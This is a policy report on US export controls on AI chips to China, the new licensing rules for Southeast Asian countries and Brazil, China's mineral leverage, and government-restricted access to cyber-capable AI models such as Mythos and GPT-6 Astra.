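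The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented chips could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Rimjhim Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports these figures from Nikkei Asia. The institute made these projections before anyone could know the effect of the November 2026 restrictions.

Nobody publishes how much compute China rents from American cloud providers. Cassia King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be adding more than 60% to China's own compute. If so, rented compute would make up more than a third of what Chinese developers use.

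For a Chinese company, renting AI chips is less risky than smuggling them, and the rented chips may be newer. But the owner can cut off access, and the US government can press the owner to do so. Smuggled chips, by contrast, are difficult to recover once they are in a Chinese data centre.

### Huawei, SMIC and the shortage of memory

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and SMIC makes most of them. Epoch AI's study of Huawei estimates that the company will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million, each much more powerful than a Huawei chip. In total computing power, Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the high end of the estimate.

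Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the calculating speed of Nvidia's H100, which shipped in 2022. Its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it fits only about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does. Huawei makes up for some of this by connecting more chips, with 384 in one of its systems compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. This takes more electricity and equipment. Nvidia's software is also far more mature.

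The tightest bottleneck in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, chips stacked beside the processor to supply it with data quickly. The United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024. Huawei had stockpiled a large amount, mostly from South Korea, and later smuggled in more. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026. If the company then relied only on Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

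Engineers who took apart Huawei's leading chip of 2025 found silicon made by TSMC, which US controls barred from supplying the company. Part of Huawei's apparent success in replacing foreign chips therefore came from evading the controls.

Huawei's sales figures look better. It expects AI chip revenue of $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. *Escape Velocity*, by the technology research firm Futurum, reports $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025 alone, almost 14 times the figure nine quarters earlier. The two sources probably count different products. Revenue is also a poor measure of quality, because Chinese buyers cannot freely choose Nvidia's best chips.

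Futurum expects China's AI processors to stop depending on other countries in 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. They disagree largely about how soon Chinese factories can supply good memory in large quantities, and how much SMIC can advance without better lithography machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine that had not yet made working chips.

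### A small gap in models and a large gap in compute

Chinese developers have also learned to do more with fewer chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, chips with slower links between them that the 2022 rule had allowed. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each word or part of a word it processes, which greatly reduces the computation needed. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, not counting earlier research or the purchase of the chips.

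DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model built on V3, surprised many Americans in January 2025. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* says it showed that the gap between the United States and China was far narrower than people had assumed. Kyle Chan, who testified to a US congressional committee in April 2026, attributed China's emphasis on efficiency partly to its limited access to compute and capital, and partly to government policy.

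From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months on an index that combines many benchmarks. In late September 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scored the best American model at 58, the best Chinese open-weight model at about 46, and Kimi K3, released in July by the Chinese company Moonshot, at 44. Such scores cover only models that outsiders can test, and differences between them do not convert precisely into months.

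The compute gap is much larger, though estimates vary with what they count. Epoch AI's data on chip owners, which leave out smuggled chips, show that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch's import data show that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts rented chips and puts China's share at about an eighth of the world's total.

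A country with a tenth of the leader's compute can be only about a year behind in model quality. Its stock of chips grows, and better methods reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given quality. If the leader has *r* times as much compute, both stocks multiply by *g* each year, and better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of *a* each year, then the follower's lag in years is ln *r* / ln(*ga*). With *r* = 10 and both *g* and *a* equal to 3, the lag is about one year. With *r* = 25, it is about a year and a half. These growth rates are illustrative, and the lag would lengthen if China's stock grew more slowly than America's.

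Followers can also benefit from published research and open-weight models, and they can concentrate their chips on a few important training runs. American developers accuse Chinese companies of training models on answers from American ones.

Chinese companies are more likely to run short of chips when they test new ideas or serve millions of customers, and benchmarks don't measure either. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Lower prices explain part of the gap, but a shortage of chips probably makes it harder for the Chinese firms to expand.

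### Minerals and the truce

China has its own chokepoint in critical minerals. It produces 99% of the world's low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to US government estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*. Manufacturers use these materials in semiconductors, batteries and weapons. China also dominates the processing of rare earths, which are metals used in powerful magnets.

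China began licensing gallium and germanium exports in August 2023. In December 2024, just after Washington tightened its chip rules, China banned sales of both materials, and of antimony, to the United States. American companies ran short, and some rerouted shipments through third countries (Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025)), as Chinese chip buyers had been doing.

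China restricted seven rare earths in April 2025, during a trade war over Trump's tariffs, and more that October. The October rules would have covered some foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. They also covered certain items made abroad with Chinese technology. *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, compares the rules' terms to the American foreign direct product rule.

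This pressure worked better than any of China's protests. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said that Washington had to resume Nvidia sales to China to restart shipments of these materials. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in South Korea in October 2025, and China suspended the ban and its October rules.

The truce is fragile. Tariff relief and the pause on the October rare-earth rules expire on 10 January 2027. On 24 November 2026 China extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban by two months, to 27 January. China still requires ordinary export licences and still bans supplying the American military, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

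Beijing had threatened countermeasures a week earlier, after the new American rule on rented chips, but has not imposed any so far. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, thinks that reviving the rare-earth controls would destroy the truce and that China needs above all to prevent further chip restrictions. Using the minerals as leverage too often would also encourage other countries to open their own mines and refineries.

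### Beijing's objections

China's Foreign Ministry accuses the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and abusing export controls to suppress China's high-tech industries. In November 2026 its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called a new US rule on AI chips "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it interfered with China's normal trade with other countries (Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*). The Commerce Ministry added that the rule went against understandings between the two presidents and promised to defend China's "sovereignty, security and development interests" (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*).

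In December 2022 China also complained to the World Trade Organization that the chip controls discriminated against it and restricted exports in ways that trade law forbids. The United States answered that these were matters of national security, which the organisation had no authority to judge. Trade law contains a security exception, but panels in other disputes have claimed the power to review its use. A ruling might not have settled the dispute, because a losing government can block it by appealing to the organisation's appeals court, which has lacked judges since 2019.

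The United States has a strong claim to control its own exports, a weaker one over a Taiwanese factory's sales, and the weakest over a Huawei chip in a Chinese data centre. American officials have also given different reasons for the controls. The 2022 rule cited weapons programmes and human-rights abuses, but a few weeks earlier the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that America should keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies. This makes it easier for Beijing to portray the controls as an attempt to hold back China's whole economy.

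China's complaint about long-arm jurisdiction has also been less convincing since October 2025, when it issued rare-earth rules with provisions that would apply abroad. China can reply that it was retaliating, and it suspended the rules before most of those provisions took effect.

### Do the controls hold China back?

Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, calls advanced chips "the one thing holding China back in AI" (Asia Financial's *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China*). Good evidence supports at least part of his claim. Huawei produces a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does, and Chinese firms pay several times the earlier price for restricted servers. SemiAnalysis found that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of a DeepSeek model. Large-scale smuggling shows that enforcement is incomplete, but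 buyers would not smuggle chips if Chinese ones were nearly as good.

The Institute for Progress argues that selling China more American chips would do little to slow Huawei. Huawei cannot meet demand because the equipment controls limit its production, and Beijing would reserve part of the market for Chinese chips in any case. The stockpile of H200s in Hong Kong supports this argument, because Beijing protected its own industry even when Washington offered a better chip than any China could make. Anthropic, an American developer that competes with Chinese companies, also wants tighter controls (*2028*, 2026).

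David Sacks, as the White House adviser on AI, argued the opposite, that selling American chips discourages Huawei and other Chinese companies from trying harder to catch up. Before the controls, Chinese developers could buy Nvidia's best chips and had little reason to struggle with Huawei's unreliable software. Now they buy from Huawei and help find the software's faults. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26% in 2021 to 7.6% in the first nine months of 2025 (Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?*). DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model, due in 2027, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950. If China eventually makes competitive chips, the United States will have lost the sales and the leverage.

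China wanted independence in chips and was subsidising its industry long before 2022, but the controls probably made that goal more urgent. Beijing's refusal to admit H200s in quantity protects Huawei, which is consistent both with this long-standing goal and with having learned from the bans not to rely on Nvidia.

The chip controls may also help Huawei by giving it customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia, while the equipment controls limit how many chips Huawei can deliver by denying SMIC better machines. So far the equipment controls seem to matter more, since Huawei can sell everything it makes and still produces little.

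Huawei's output after its stockpile runs out will be the best test of the controls. If production keeps growing quickly with Chinese memory and processors, Futurum's forecast will look sound and the case for the controls much weaker. If production stalls near 1% of Nvidia's, the equipment controls are working, regardless of Huawei's revenue. DeepSeek's V5 will show whether a leading Chinese developer can train a competitive model mainly on domestic chips. If the gap between Chinese and American models widens after the new limits on renting American compute, that would suggest rented compute had been keeping it narrow.

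## AI chip licensing for countries that are not the target

Much of the smuggled and rented computing power that reached China passed through countries the controls did not target. The United States has tried twice to bring such countries under its rules. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered almost the whole world and capped the number of chips most countries could import, but Washington abandoned it before exporters had to comply. The rule of November 2026 requires licences for five countries with just over 600 million people. It also limits how much computing power a data centre anywhere may provide to Chinese companies. Both rules rest on American export law, so no other government had to agree to them.

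### Three tiers and a national quota

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers, a week before it left office. Companies from the top tier, the United States and 18 allies including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy AI chips almost freely. China, Russia, Iran and about twenty other places in the bottom tier, most of them under American arms embargoes, could buy none. The middle tier covered everyone else, roughly five billion people. Press reports put it at about 120 countries, though counting every remaining UN member gives about 150. *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), a guide by the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, lists India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates in the middle tier and compares the scheme to Allied rationing in the First World War.

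A middle-tier country could import chips with up to about 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) between 2025 and 2027, equivalent to some 50,000 Nvidia H100s. Small orders, up to about 1,700 chips a year for one buyer, did not count towards this cap. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington and aligning its export controls with American ones.

A middle-tier company that met American security standards could apply to become an approved buyer and install up to about 320,000 chips, more than six times the cap for its whole country. Hughes Hubbard & Reed warned that companies without this approval would have to race one another for the national quota. American cloud companies could get a broader approval, but had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. As well as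 preventing smuggling, the rule would therefore have kept most of the largest data centres in the United States and allied countries.

The tiers divided the European Union, although goods move freely within its single market. Ten members were in the top tier and 17, including Poland, Portugal, Austria and Greece, were in the middle tier. The European Commission protested on the day of publication that the union was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland's government also objected. Poland belongs to NATO, but the rule gave it the same status as countries that had no alliance with the United States.

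Nvidia called the rule misguided and argued that it would push foreign buyers towards other suppliers. John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, was "deeply disappointed" (*SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls*, 2025).

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The middle-tier governments had made much the same complaint, and they had a powerful ally in the American chip industry, which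 wanted to sell to them. President Trump was touring the Gulf that week and announcing chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

The department still tried to limit how American chips were used in third countries. According to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, another briefing from the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it also warned companies about letting American chips train or run Chinese AI models.

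In guidance of 31 May 2026, the department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), said its leniency over the Diffusion Rule did not cover chips for companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country, wherever the chips were going, because the licence requirement for those chips predated the rule. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore still needed a licence to import restricted chips, but it could generally rent them from a Malaysian company without one. The November 2026 rule closed most of that gap and formally repealed the tiers and caps, along with a control on model weights.

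### Five countries and an exemption for American firms

Since 19 November 2026 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. About 40 countries already faced such a requirement, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Officials decide each application individually. They consider how effective the destination country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with American enforcement, according to the National Law Review (2026).

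The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Earlier press reports had also named Norway and South Africa, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). The Commerce Department will also monitor governments that tolerate evasion. These governments could face import restrictions, limits on sales of other kinds of chips, and a lower standing in the American export-control system, according to Correio Braziliense's *EUA impõem restrições à exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026).

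Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation discussed the choice of countries in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. Southeast Asia had long been a main transit hub for chips, and the White House had said that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand. He called Brazil the outlier, and his best guess was that Washington worried about Brazil's many data centres and looser rules on disclosing who runs a company.

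Buyers do not need a licence if they or their ultimate parent company are headquartered in the United States. The exporter must instead send the department monthly reports on the parties, products and quantities. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo without a licence, while a Brazilian competitor has to wait for the US government's decision. ABES, an association of about 2,000 Brazilian software and technology companies, complained that this could create unequal competition, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026).

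The exemption has a reasonable security justification, since American authorities can inspect and punish an American company more easily than a foreign one. It also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage in the countries whose cooperation Washington needs, and makes the rule easier to defend at home because those companies have less reason to lobby against it. Nvidia did lobby against the rule, this time without success.

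### The limit on rented computing power

The other half of the rule applies to data centres everywhere, including those in allied countries. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Cambodia, Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo among these countries, though Chinese companies are by far the most likely to rent this much computing power.

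The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100 chips. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and multiplying that figure by 8 gives roughly 15,800 TPP. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, or about 36,000 TPP each, which fits the newer Blackwell generation.

DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. Under a limit of 760 chips, the training would have taken about five months instead of the less than two months it took on roughly 2,000 chips. The limit would have slowed V3 without preventing it, but training the leading models of 2026 takes far more computing power.

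An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting work between sites that it runs as a single system. It may be harder to stop a company from renting smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres. This arrangement would be inconvenient for training one large model, but it could work well for answering customers' questions.

Suppliers must also find out who owns or controls a data centre's customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, the rule presumes that the supplier knew about a forbidden use. Holland & Knight notes that the rule also covers intermediaries, such as a company outside China that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company. Chips already in a data centre can come under the control if the operator later starts serving restricted customers.

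The legal basis is new. Fedasiuk recalls that the Commerce Department considered regulating computing power in the mid-2000s, but its lawyers concluded that it had no authority. The House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access in January 2026, and the administration acted before Congress had finished. The rule mostly regulates the chips, requiring a licence to supply them to a data centre that rents out too much of their power. This gives the US government a firmer claim than regulating a Malaysian company's rental contracts directly would, though the effect on that company may be much the same.

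Only data centres that were already selling large amounts of computing power to restricted customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Early reports differed on when the rule took effect, and Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA vão limitar uso de chips americanos em data centers do Brasil* incorrectly reported that the whole rule would start after 90 days.

Lawyers also describe the United Arab Emirates' position differently. Holland & Knight treats its licence requirement as new, while Legal 500 presents it as a continuation of favourable terms from July 2026. They agree that most shipments need a licence, but that those involving only pre-approved buyers and users do not. Legal 500 adds that officials will normally approve licence applications.

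### How the five governments answered

Malaysia had started to adapt more than a year earlier. In July 2025, days after Bloomberg reported that Washington planned to restrict chip shipments to the country, the trade ministry began requiring permits to export American AI chips or move them through Malaysia. The ministry stressed that companies had to comply with international obligations to avoid secondary sanctions (penalties on third parties), according to Malay Mail's *Malaysia acts to avoid US sanctions amid escalating global AI chip war* (2025).

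When the new rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to follow it. He said that Malaysia does not make the chips, and that anyone who wants to buy them from the United States has to accept American rules (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*). He promised to pass the requirements on to all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had explained them.

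Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their electricity use and how many AI chips they import. The chip requirement will cover only chips under American export controls, not Chinese chips, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The government expects to introduce a data-centre bill in 2027. For now, the trade ministry has no details of operators' Chinese customers. Some operators may not have them either, because they provide only the building and power and cannot easily see who is using the machines.

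Malaysian ministers questioned some American claims. Johari had seen no documents showing that data-centre tenants had re-exported chips, and he wanted Washington to check the buyers itself and tell Malaysia who they were. After the United States blacklisted three companies that it described as Malaysian, the government said only two were. But it promised to tell data centres not to serve the blacklisted firms, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

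Singapore was more concerned about its reputation. In a statement quoted in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026), its government condemned companies that use their association with the country to evade other countries' laws. Singapore also opened talks with the United States on trusted access for its companies. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said her country was prepared for the rule, did not want to be a transit point for chips bound for China, and would examine data centres more closely.

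Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies about its effects. Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials had raided the local office of Megaspeed, the company at the centre of the smuggling allegations, as part of an inquiry requested by the FBI. They found server racks with no AI processors in them.

Brazil was the least accommodating of the five, though hardly defiant. President Lula's government set up a task force to measure the effects, and officials did not rule out negotiating or challenging the restrictions. But Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips* reported little alarm in the government. Officials recognised that the United States controlled much of the supply and so had great influence over who could buy chips.

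China protested far more strongly than any of the five, although Chinese companies could still apply for access through a licensed data centre. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and called for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*.

### Delayed data centres

On the morning of the announcement, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell more than 5% and Nvidia's shares fell just over 2%. Intel fell more than 6% and Micron more than 7%, though both sell far fewer of the restricted processors, so the rule probably does not explain the whole decline.

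The effects on investment will take longer to appear. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, said that lenders would hold back as long as they didn't know when the chips would arrive. Some Malaysian deals were on hold before the announcement. He expected new projects to be delayed by months and operators that serve Chinese customers to have the most difficulty.

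Malaysia has the most at stake in Southeast Asia. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Data centres and cloud services made up more than a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. Even so, CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the rule would reduce economic growth in 2027 by only 0.19 percentage points in its worst case, which assumes six months of disruption and the postponement of a quarter of current construction.

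A cost of this size gives Malaysia a reason to negotiate but not to quarrel with the only country that can approve the chips. If it resists, it also faces penalties that could affect much more of its trade.

### Sovereign AI and other hedges

Many governments have begun "sovereign AI" programmes, which aim to put data centres and models under national control. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund in February 2025 for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. India's government subsidises access to tens of thousands of chips for its researchers and start-ups, and Brazil adopted a 23-billion-real AI plan in 2024 that includes a supercomputer.

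These programmes offer some protection if a foreign cloud company raises its prices or withdraws its service, but much less against an export control, because most of the chips come from Nvidia. The new rule makes sovereign AI harder to achieve in the five listed countries. Hendrichs includes research institutes and sovereign AI projects among those affected because they want to own their chips, while companies that rent from an American cloud provider will notice less change. The easiest way for a Brazilian or Thai company to get computing power is now to depend on an American company, which sovereign AI was supposed to avoid.

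Chinese chips are the obvious alternative to American ones, but Huawei has few to spare for export, and Malaysia's experience shows that even discussing them can be risky. In May 2025, a week after the US government issued a warning about Huawei's Ascend chips, Malaysian deputy minister Teo Nie Ching announced that the country would run a national AI system on them and install 3,000 by 2026. Her office withdrew the statement within about a day.

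Hedging is easier with Chinese software. In 2025 Singapore's national AI programme built a version of its Southeast Asian language model on Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Earlier versions had used American models. Qwen runs on American chips, and using it requires no American export licence. Southeast Asian governments have also welcomed data-centre investment from both China and the United States. Maria Monica Wihardja, a researcher in Singapore, told CNA that this policy adds to American suspicion.

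The Gulf states have bargained for access more successfully than anyone else. In 2023 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips bound for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati company G42 removed Chinese equipment from its systems to satisfy Washington, and in 2025 the Emirates promised to invest in American data centres as well as their own. That November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. The Emirates' favourable terms in 2026 followed from this relationship.

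Few countries can offer as much capital, cheap energy and diplomatic value as the Emirates. Brazil has large reserves of rare earths, and The Rio Times' *US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil* (2026) mentions a Brazilian offer of minerals for chips. Singapore's main bargaining asset is a working export control system, which Indonesia lacks and Thailand has not fully put into practice. Countries that bargain separately can get better terms, but they are less likely to demand a common rule that treats them equally.

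### Compliance without a vote

Johari's argument is the best case for calling this consent. Nobody has to buy an American chip, and a seller may attach conditions to a sale. A Malaysian data centre operator that accepts the conditions has made a choice, much as the European firms did when they signed the licence agreements that Washington relied on in the 1982 pipeline dispute.

Buyers have no good alternative, so their agreement is only partly voluntary, and it does not commit their governments. The five governments had no vote on the rule. They and their companies can send comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect, but the department does not have to follow those comments. Fear of secondary sanctions also played a part, at least in Malaysia, whose trade ministry openly mentioned them in 2025.

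Fear and self-interest, two of Hurd's three reasons for obeying a rule, explain most of what these governments have done. Singapore's statement comes closest to the third, a belief that the rule is legitimate, because it expresses respect for other countries' laws. But Singapore's economy also depends on its reputation as a trusted place to do business, so it is hard to separate principle from self-interest. Thailand may have its own reasons for not wanting smugglers, whatever it thinks of the American list.

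European governments defied Washington in 1982 partly because Alsthom could make the disputed rotors itself. No company in the five countries can make a substitute for Nvidia's chips. The 17 European Union members in the middle tier could not make one either, but the European Commission spoke for them in 2025, and Nvidia wanted the same outcome they did. The five countries have issued no joint protest, and each has dealt with Washington on its own.

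## Restricted access to the most capable AI models

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model it would not sell to the public because it was too good at finding flaws in software. About 50 organisations, nearly all American, got access. In September OpenAI restricted the cyber abilities of its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Even a country with plenty of American chips can now be refused full use of the best American models.

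The two companies choose who can use their models, and the US government increasingly influences those choices. Neither company offers its models in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, which together have about 1.7 billion people. For eighteen days in June 2026, a US order barred all foreigners, nearly eight billion people, from using Anthropic's newest models. No foreign government had agreed to either restriction.

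### Who may use Mythos and Astra

Mythos searches a program's code for mistakes that an intruder could exploit and works out how to exploit them. It can also combine several minor weaknesses into one serious attack. Anthropic gave the preview to companies such as Amazon, Apple and Google so that they could repair their software first. Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* reports that the only foreign body on the original list was the UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests AI models.

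On 2 June, after weeks of consultation that included the US government, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company looked for organisations whose code many others rely on. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic declined to name the new members, but press reports identified Samsung and NATO among them, and India as one of the countries.

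In October Anthropic opened applications more widely. Its *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access. Security teams and independent researchers can apply for the lowest, which covers defensive work, and usually hear back within two days. Companies that carry out authorised break-ins to test their clients' security can apply for the second level for up to 75 people. The highest is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews each application for it "in collaboration with the US government". The rules do not specify which countries are eligible.

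OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to some cybersecurity customers on 3 September and to other paying customers afterwards (Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. In November the company launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for vulnerability research. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said Astra had been through a voluntary White House review and officials had asked for no changes to its safeguards (Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra modelini duyurdu! Üst düzey güvenlik açıklarını buluyor*).

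### Eighteen days in June

What had happened to Anthropic affects what "voluntary" means here. In early June, the company released Mythos 5 to vetted partners and Fable 5 to everyone. They were the same model, but Fable had safeguards that redirected questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model.

Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June that required it to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It shut both down for all customers to make sure it complied. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the method had revealed only minor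 flaws, which other public models could also find.

Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process for doing so. The company had been in a public dispute with the Pentagon since February over limits on military use of its models, which gave outsiders another reason to wonder about the order.

On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The same day, OpenAI said it would initially release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. The administration had asked it to do so, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide, but MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls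 on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 was cleared only for American organisations.

In the 1982 pipeline dispute, European governments could tell their companies to deliver anyway. They had no similar option in June 2026, because customers used the models over the internet and Anthropic could switch off access. As long as the weights stay on the developer's servers, this control is tighter than any export licence for chips.

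### Foreign governments ask to be let in

Most of the excluded governments that spoke publicly wanted access for themselves and did not argue that Mythos should be open to everyone. In April Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, said that a danger such as the Strait of Hormuz was well understood, whereas Mythos was an unknown. India's government called ministries together to protect the country's financial sector. China and Russia took no public position, according to To Vima's *Τι είναι και τι θέλει το Mythos* (2026).

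JPMorgan Chase and other American banks had access to Anthropic's Mythos model, but European banks did not. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, made the broadest demand that spring. He wanted all institutions to have access, both for fair competition and to prevent misuse, according to Antena 3's *Băncile europene ar putea primi acces la Mythos, modelul AI al Anthropic*.

Japan's government also lobbied for access, and it joined the programme on 2 June along with several Japanese financial institutions. The finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said Japan was "very grateful".

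The European Union waited longer. European Commission officials met Anthropic at least three times in April without reaching a deal. On 1 June the Commission confirmed an offer of access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the two sides still had to settle the terms, including what access Anthropic would get to EU systems in return. The United States then issued its order. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early users, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept the preview version throughout, but ENISA was cut off.

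The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". ENISA finally received Mythos 5 in September. By then Anthropic had a newer version, 5.1, which it gave to neither ENISA nor the British institute, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, European researchers disagreed about what to do next. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for joint European investment modelled on Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not build a rival to Mythos and should secure access by contract, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Röttger's plan could work sooner, since Europe is short of large data centres and electricity. But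 a contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, when the company had no choice about the shutdown, so the US government would have to guarantee access.

In November Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, also criticized the administration for withholding Mythos from intelligence partners such as Australia, whose security agencies the order had shut out (Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*).

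### Copied weights and copied answers

A developer can lose control of a model in several ways that don't apply to chips. Someone may steal the weights, and the owner can't switch off a stolen copy. The weights of DeepSeek's V3 take up roughly 700 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. There is no public sign that anyone has stolen Mythos's weights, but a small group of unauthorised users apparently got into the preview version within weeks of its announcement, according to a Bloomberg report that To Vima cites.

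Competitors can also copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains another model to produce similar answers. The second model learns from worked solutions that would have been expensive to discover independently. In January 2025, DeepSeek demonstrated this by training smaller open models on about 800,000 examples produced largely with its own R1 model. One with only 7 billion weights far outscored OpenAI's GPT-4o on a mathematics competition.

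American companies prohibit this use of their models but struggle to detect it, because each question can look like ordinary work. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The figures are Anthropic's own, and it competes with all three companies.

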